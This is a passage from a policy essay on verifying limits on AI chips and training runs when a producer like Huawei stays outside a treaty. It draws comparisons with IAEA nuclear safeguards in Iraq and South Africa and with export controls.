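Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Over 80 percent of the electricity that data centres use has nothing to do with AI, so a search would mostly lead inspectors to the wrong buildings, including some that run secret government networks. This is good advice when there is a production record to track chips from. If one producer is not counted, inspectors have to fall back on searching for buildings.

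Estimates differ on how well a state could hide a large cluster. The draft agreement expects intelligence agencies to be able to find sites down to about 10,000 H100e. *How to Catch a GPU* gives the same threshold for sites that nobody is trying to hide, but cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. It notes that its 10,000 figure is based on one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may see more than outside researchers can. The paper's more cautious view seems safer for an agreement between rivals, who should expect each other to try to hide clusters.

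Even if satellites miss a hidden data centre, any of the builders, electricians, cooling engineers and AI researchers it needs might reveal it. The draft agreement rates whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every cluster size, and proposes offering them asylum and money. It also suggests interviewing AI researchers and tracking where they work, because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. A sudden run of unexplained departures might reveal a secret project before anyone found its chips. But nobody can reliably estimate how likely any of this is to work, and a small site needs fewer people who might talk.

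Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination if they work independently. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites, electricity records and informants each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a site within a year. The site then has a 34 percent chance of staying undiscovered for one year and a 4 percent chance of staying undiscovered for three.

That would seriously deter a long project, but a cluster of 1,000 H100e needs only four weeks to reach 10^24 operations, and its chance of going undetected for a month is about 91 percent. Inspectors would do better to focus on the slower stages, when the state is collecting the chips and fitting out the building.

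### Inspectors without mechanisms, and neither

The uncounted producer has so far kept inspectors out, but it could admit them without installing an on-chip mechanism.

Suppose Huawei refused to put any foreign mechanism in its Ascend chips but let inspectors into the factories and data centres. The mechanisms would cover no Ascend chips, but the production record would be as good as the coalition's own, because inspectors could number each chip as it left the packaging plant and follow it to its owner.

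Checking the declared chips would then take little work. If Huawei declared all 1.5 million chips it is due to make in 2026 but had secretly moved 10,000 of them, or about 5,000 H100e, one declared chip in 150 would be missing. A random sample of about 350 chips would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing, by the same kind of calculation as for compromised FlexHEG devices. The outside estimate, by contrast, would have to be accurate to within 0.6 percent to reveal the same 5,000 H100e. Huawei might try to move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and guarded perimeters. They think governments could begin this kind of monitoring with existing technology, whereas secure on-chip location checks are at least two years away.

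Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. Without help from the chips, they could do the following:

- limit the speed of the cables between groups of chips, which leaves enough capacity to run finished models but makes large training runs inefficient
- rerun samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match
- add up the hours that each chip spent on work they had checked, and see whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden run
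- have chips switched off, and confirm that they stay off, if nothing else gives enough assurance

Scher and Thiergart warn that the checks on work are hard to secure against a skilled state, and that both sides may struggle to find a data centre they trust. These measures are also intrusive, because they would put foreigners at sites that matter a great deal to China's economy and perhaps to its army. A good on-chip mechanism would make many of the visits unnecessary, which is its main advantage in a treaty. But a treaty could start without one, as the draft agreement does, by giving inspectors continuing physical access at first while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms.

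The draft can assume such access because it makes China a founder. The United States and China would be the first two members of the governing council, each with a veto. Chinese factories would be monitored like everyone else's, so on paper the draft has no large uncounted producer. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

A producer that refuses both mechanisms and inspectors is a far worse problem. The coalition has no directory to sample from and can only estimate "chips made", and no rule obliges the producer to declare anything. The coalition can withhold memory and chip-making equipment to limit how many chips the producer makes. Barnett recommends that governments start now by allowing such equipment only into countries likely to accept verification later. This advice comes rather late for China, where SMIC and CXMT already have working plants.

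Barnett thinks that a few uncooperative states might be manageable through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but that enough untracked hardware in those states could make the whole scheme unworkable. The draft agreement would also let its members go beyond sanctions and take other measures to disrupt a dangerous project. That threat might deter a small country with a few thousand smuggled chips, but it seems unlikely to work against China, which has nuclear weapons and makes its own chips.

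The coalition could instead set a limit high enough to remain effective despite the error in the chip count. A ban on training runs above 10^27 operations would remain effective for some time with a few thousand uncounted Ascend chips, or even a hundred thousand. It would also permit runs up to a thousand times larger than the draft agreement allows.

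## Nuclear safeguards: accounting for material while some states stayed outside

Nobody has yet run a chip-accounting scheme, so the best evidence of how one might fail comes from accounting for uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tracked these materials for more than fifty years through inspections and record checks, which it calls safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but coverage has never been universal. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts ten states that have made no commitment to stay without nuclear weapons: five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and five that belong to no treaty of this kind.

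### Some of a state's material, or all of it

The older type of safeguards agreement, which dates from 1965, covers only particular items or plants. A state that imports a reactor might let inspectors check that reactor and its fuel but nothing else. A comprehensive agreement, based on a 1972 model, requires the government to declare all its nuclear material. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), only India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan still have the older type. All four have developed nuclear weapons.

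South Africa had the older type of safeguards agreement until 1991. Inspectors regularly visited its Safari-1 research reactor, a neighbouring laboratory for radioactive material, and the Koeberg power station. Kelley, who later took part in inspections there, reports that none of these places had weapons activity. But South Africa was making bomb material at an enrichment plant next to the reactor site, which it kept closed to inspectors. A country would be in a similar position if every AI chip it imported had a location check but the chips it made itself did not.

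Even under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors have to check whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete. It is correct if the state has everything it listed, and complete if it left nothing out. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recollections recorded by PNNL, an American government laboratory, former inspectors describe debating whether a correct declaration was necessarily complete and deciding that it was not. Inspectors can test correctness by counting and measuring at declared sites, but they need evidence from elsewhere to test completeness.

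### Iraq: declared material in order, and a hidden programme

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that those facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors had no hard information about what went on in the rest.

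After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it on 3 April 1991 to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records how the answer changed:

- **18 April:** Iraq had nothing to declare.
- **27 April:** It had some nuclear material and facilities.
- **7 July:** It had a substantial secret programme to enrich uranium.
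- **Late July:** It had more undeclared material, and had secretly made fuel, irradiated it in a reactor that inspectors visited, and separated plutonium from it.

The July declarations revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. It had imported some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and extracted some from its own phosphate ore while making fertiliser. Import records could not have revealed the uranium Iraq produced itself. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) identify the same gap for AI chips, because a state can avoid customs checks by making chips itself.

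Inspectors could find most of the material Iraq had declared before the war. Iraq had moved some highly enriched uranium during the bombing and buried it in farmland, but it readily showed inspectors the pits. The old accounts were therefore largely correct, though far from complete. Iraq had secretly produced only six grams of plutonium, much too little for a weapon, but it had done so in a reactor under safeguards.

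Accounting also could not stop Iraq from using the declared material. According to exportcontrols.info, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to turn its safeguarded uranium into a weapon. Inspectors visited only twice a year, so Iraq could have had months to work before anyone noticed. A location check on a chip has the same limitation, since it only gives a warning.

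Inspectors found the enrichment programme by other means. Iraq said Tarmiya was a transformer factory, but its electricity supply was far too large for one. Aerial photographs then showed people outside Tuwaitha digging up large discs, which were magnets for separating uranium isotopes. In late June, guards refused to let inspectors into a military camp where the inspectors expected to find the equipment. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles.

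These discoveries depended on intelligence from governments and on inspectors' power to go anywhere and question anyone, which Iraq accepted only because it had lost a war. Under ordinary safeguards, the IAEA had the right to demand special inspections of suspicious sites, but Kelley says it has hardly ever done so because this could cause a diplomatic crisis. A coalition could not expect China to grant the access that Iraq did.

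The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and makes it easier for them to visit undeclared sites. Inspectors had repeatedly missed secret facilities in states with only a comprehensive agreement. Baker finds no known major failure in states that also have the protocol. This newer record is encouraging, but it includes few known attempts to cheat and would not show any that went undetected.

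### South Africa: fifteen years of production on paper

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA its first full inventory, which included a large stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU). HEU is at least 20 percent uranium-235, compared with 0.7 percent for natural uranium. Inspectors had to work out whether the stock was all the HEU South Africa had made since the 1970s.

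An enrichment plant divides uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called depleted uranium, with less. None of the uranium-235 disappears, so:

uranium-235 in HEU = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in other products − uranium-235 in depleted uranium

The plant's managers had measured the HEU carefully, but they put little value on the depleted uranium and never weighed or analysed it accurately. There was a great deal of it. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the total as 370,643 kg, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 percent and a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. That small error, applied to so much material, becomes:

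370,643 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg of uranium-235

Doubling this for roughly 95 percent confidence gives 526 kg. Cochran calculated that the HEU should contain about 758 kg of uranium-235, so the uncertainty was more than two-thirds of the amount inspectors were trying to check.

Cochran inferred from South African statements that the apparent shortfall was probably between 88 and 105 kg, about enough for two bombs. The margin of error was much larger, equivalent to nearly ten bombs at Cochran's upper estimate of 54 kg of uranium-235 per bomb. The balance alone could not show whether the missing uranium was in the waste or in a hidden store.

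Inspectors therefore turned to the plant's daily records. The rules required South Africa to keep these for only five years, but IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that many went back to the mid-1970s. They included electricity consumption from 1980. A former inspector recalls reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. Laboratories in several countries dated samples of the records, partly from the ink, to check that nobody had forged them later.

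The 1992 report found apparent discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants, but no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that further work on the records had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the plant that made HEU. Inspectors had also calculated how much HEU the plant could have produced, and the result was consistent with the declaration. They had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the second plant, which made only low-enriched fuel for power stations.

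Outside estimates were also reasonably good. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, put total production at about 990 kg of HEU with an average enrichment of 68 percent, or roughly 673 kg of uranium-235. Cochran's estimate was 662 kg, though he and Albright treated reactor fuel slightly differently. Cochran had the advantage of figures that South Africa had chosen to publish.

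Inspectors could count the material accurately and still not know its purpose. In 1992, they visited a military site in the Kalahari desert and found no evidence of a nuclear test. South Africa had not tested a device there, but it had dug two shafts to prepare for a test. It admitted to the weapons programme only in March 1993.

Even with South Africa's full cooperation, settling the last details took many years. Inspectors had to estimate the uranium in thousands of waste drums. The IAEA did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was accounted for until 2010.

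### Conditions on nuclear exports

The NPT requires members to put safeguards on the nuclear goods they export. In 1974, a committee of exporting states published the "trigger list", so called because selling anything on it triggers safeguards (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). India tested a nuclear device the same year, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

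At first, an outsider could buy from these exporters by accepting safeguards on the purchase alone. South Africa could import reactor fuel under inspection while it enriched uranium for weapons nearby. The group's 27 members closed this gap in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. Under the new condition, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status had to accept safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities. The group exempted existing contracts and supplies essential to the safety of existing plants.

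The Chip Security Act resembles the older rule because its checks would apply only to exported American chips. An equivalent of the 1992 rule would allow accelerator sales only to countries that opened all their accelerators to inspection, including those they made themselves.

South Africa joined the NPT before the 1992 rule, so the rule cannot explain why it joined. Kelley points instead to radical changes within the country. Earlier American restrictions held back a civilian project for about 17 years but did not stop the weapons programme, which had its own enrichment plant. The United States stopped supplying fuel for the Safari-1 reactor in the mid-1970s, and by 1977 South Africa had cut the reactor's power from 20 megawatts to 5 to save fuel. South Africa later made its own fuel, but the reactor did not return to full power until 1994.

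Other outsiders wanted what the suppliers offered but would not accept their terms. India and Pakistan have applied to join the group, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the group turned them down because they are not NPT members. India says it wants access to nuclear materials for its power stations. In 2008, the group exempted India from the 1992 condition, although India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. An outsider that can meet its own most important needs may be able to wait until the coalition changes its terms.

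The 1992 condition probably works best on states that need imports and have no weapons programme to protect. Its effect on these states is hard to measure, because a country that never starts a programme leaves little evidence of why. China's position on chips is closer to India's, since it wants foreign accelerators but can make some of its own.

### The Khan network: supply from outside the group

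Export conditions also fail when a buyer can find a supplier that does not apply them. Pakistan belonged to neither the NPT nor the suppliers' group, and A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, ran a secret network that sold enrichment technology. The network's customers included Libya, an NPT member, so a producer outside the treaty could help a state inside it to cheat.

Kelley reports that Libya received coaching in how to enrich uranium, along with drawings and instructions for a bomb. Western intelligence agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the network, but the bomb design surprised them. Routine accounting had not exposed the programme, which Libya gave up in late 2003, after the American-led invasion of Iraq.

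The programme was already failing by then, despite the outside help. A buyer may spend years learning to operate enrichment equipment. An imported Ascend would be useful much sooner, so sales by an independent chip producer could weaken a coalition faster than Khan's sales did. If the producer also sold chip designs and manufacturing knowledge, the coalition might eventually face several uncounted producers.

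### How far the comparison holds for chips

Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify rules on large AI training runs. With enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. Rough calculations suggest that direct inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The preparation includes developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data, and setting up an early verification system that states can strengthen later.

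The argument also depends on two conditions. Ordinary consumer chips must not be an easy substitute for the specialised ones, and states outside the agreement must be cautious, too far behind to matter, or deterred or blocked from dangerous development. Huawei's production makes the second condition harder to meet if China stays outside.

Chips differ from nuclear material in ways that help inspectors and in ways that hinder them.

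| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Effect on accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Often powder, gas or liquid, measured with some error | Separate items with serial numbers | Easier, if the producer shares its records |
| Amount that matters | One bomb: about 8% of South Africa's total production | 5,000 H100e: 0.6% of Huawei's 2026 output | Harder under strict training limits |
| Physical traces | Radiation and tell-tale particles | Heat and power use, like many other machines | Harder, especially at small sites |
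| Civilian use | Mainly power, research and medicine | Many kinds of business | Harder, because the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work |
| Useful life | Decades or longer | Usually several years | Easier, because old gaps matter less with time |

Most of the trouble in accounting for South Africa's nuclear material came from errors in estimating its concentration. Serial numbers would avoid this problem for chips, because inspectors could check whether each chip is present. But inspectors would need to know which serial numbers exist, and if a producer shares nothing, they could only roughly estimate from outside how many chips it made.

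Inspectors can check a random sample, so the large number of chips is less of a problem than it might seem. The main difficulty is that a dangerous cluster, such as the 5,000 H100e in the table, can be a very small fraction of production. Under the loosest proposed training limit, however, a state would have to hide about a third of Huawei's 2026 output to cheat within 100 days, so chip accounting could tolerate a larger error than South Africa's uranium accounting did.

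Chips' lack of radiation would matter most in searches for small sites. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and pick up particles that reveal secret work, and chips leave no comparable trace. But inspectors uncovered much of Iraq's nuclear programme through photographs, documents and an electricity supply that did not match the stated use. Those methods would also work on large data centres.

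Declarations are useful even when a state lies, because detailed lies are easier to check. Baker gives the example of Syria, which said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. A chip maker that declared its sales by customer and date would give inspectors claims to compare with delivery records and electricity bills.

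South Africa's experience offers the most practical lesson for a producer outside an agreement today. Inspectors could count its past production because it had kept records for much longer than the rules required. Huawei and SMIC could start keeping records of wafers, failed chips and finished products now, without showing them to anyone. Inspectors can't date digital files by their ink, as they can paper records, so the companies could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files each month. If China later joined an agreement, inspectors could use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had changed the files since those were published. They would still need other evidence that the records were accurate when the companies made them.

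Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system also fits the nuclear record, since all the strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. But the changes came slowly. The IAEA took 25 years to go from the comprehensive agreement of 1972 to the Additional Protocol, and it acted only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.
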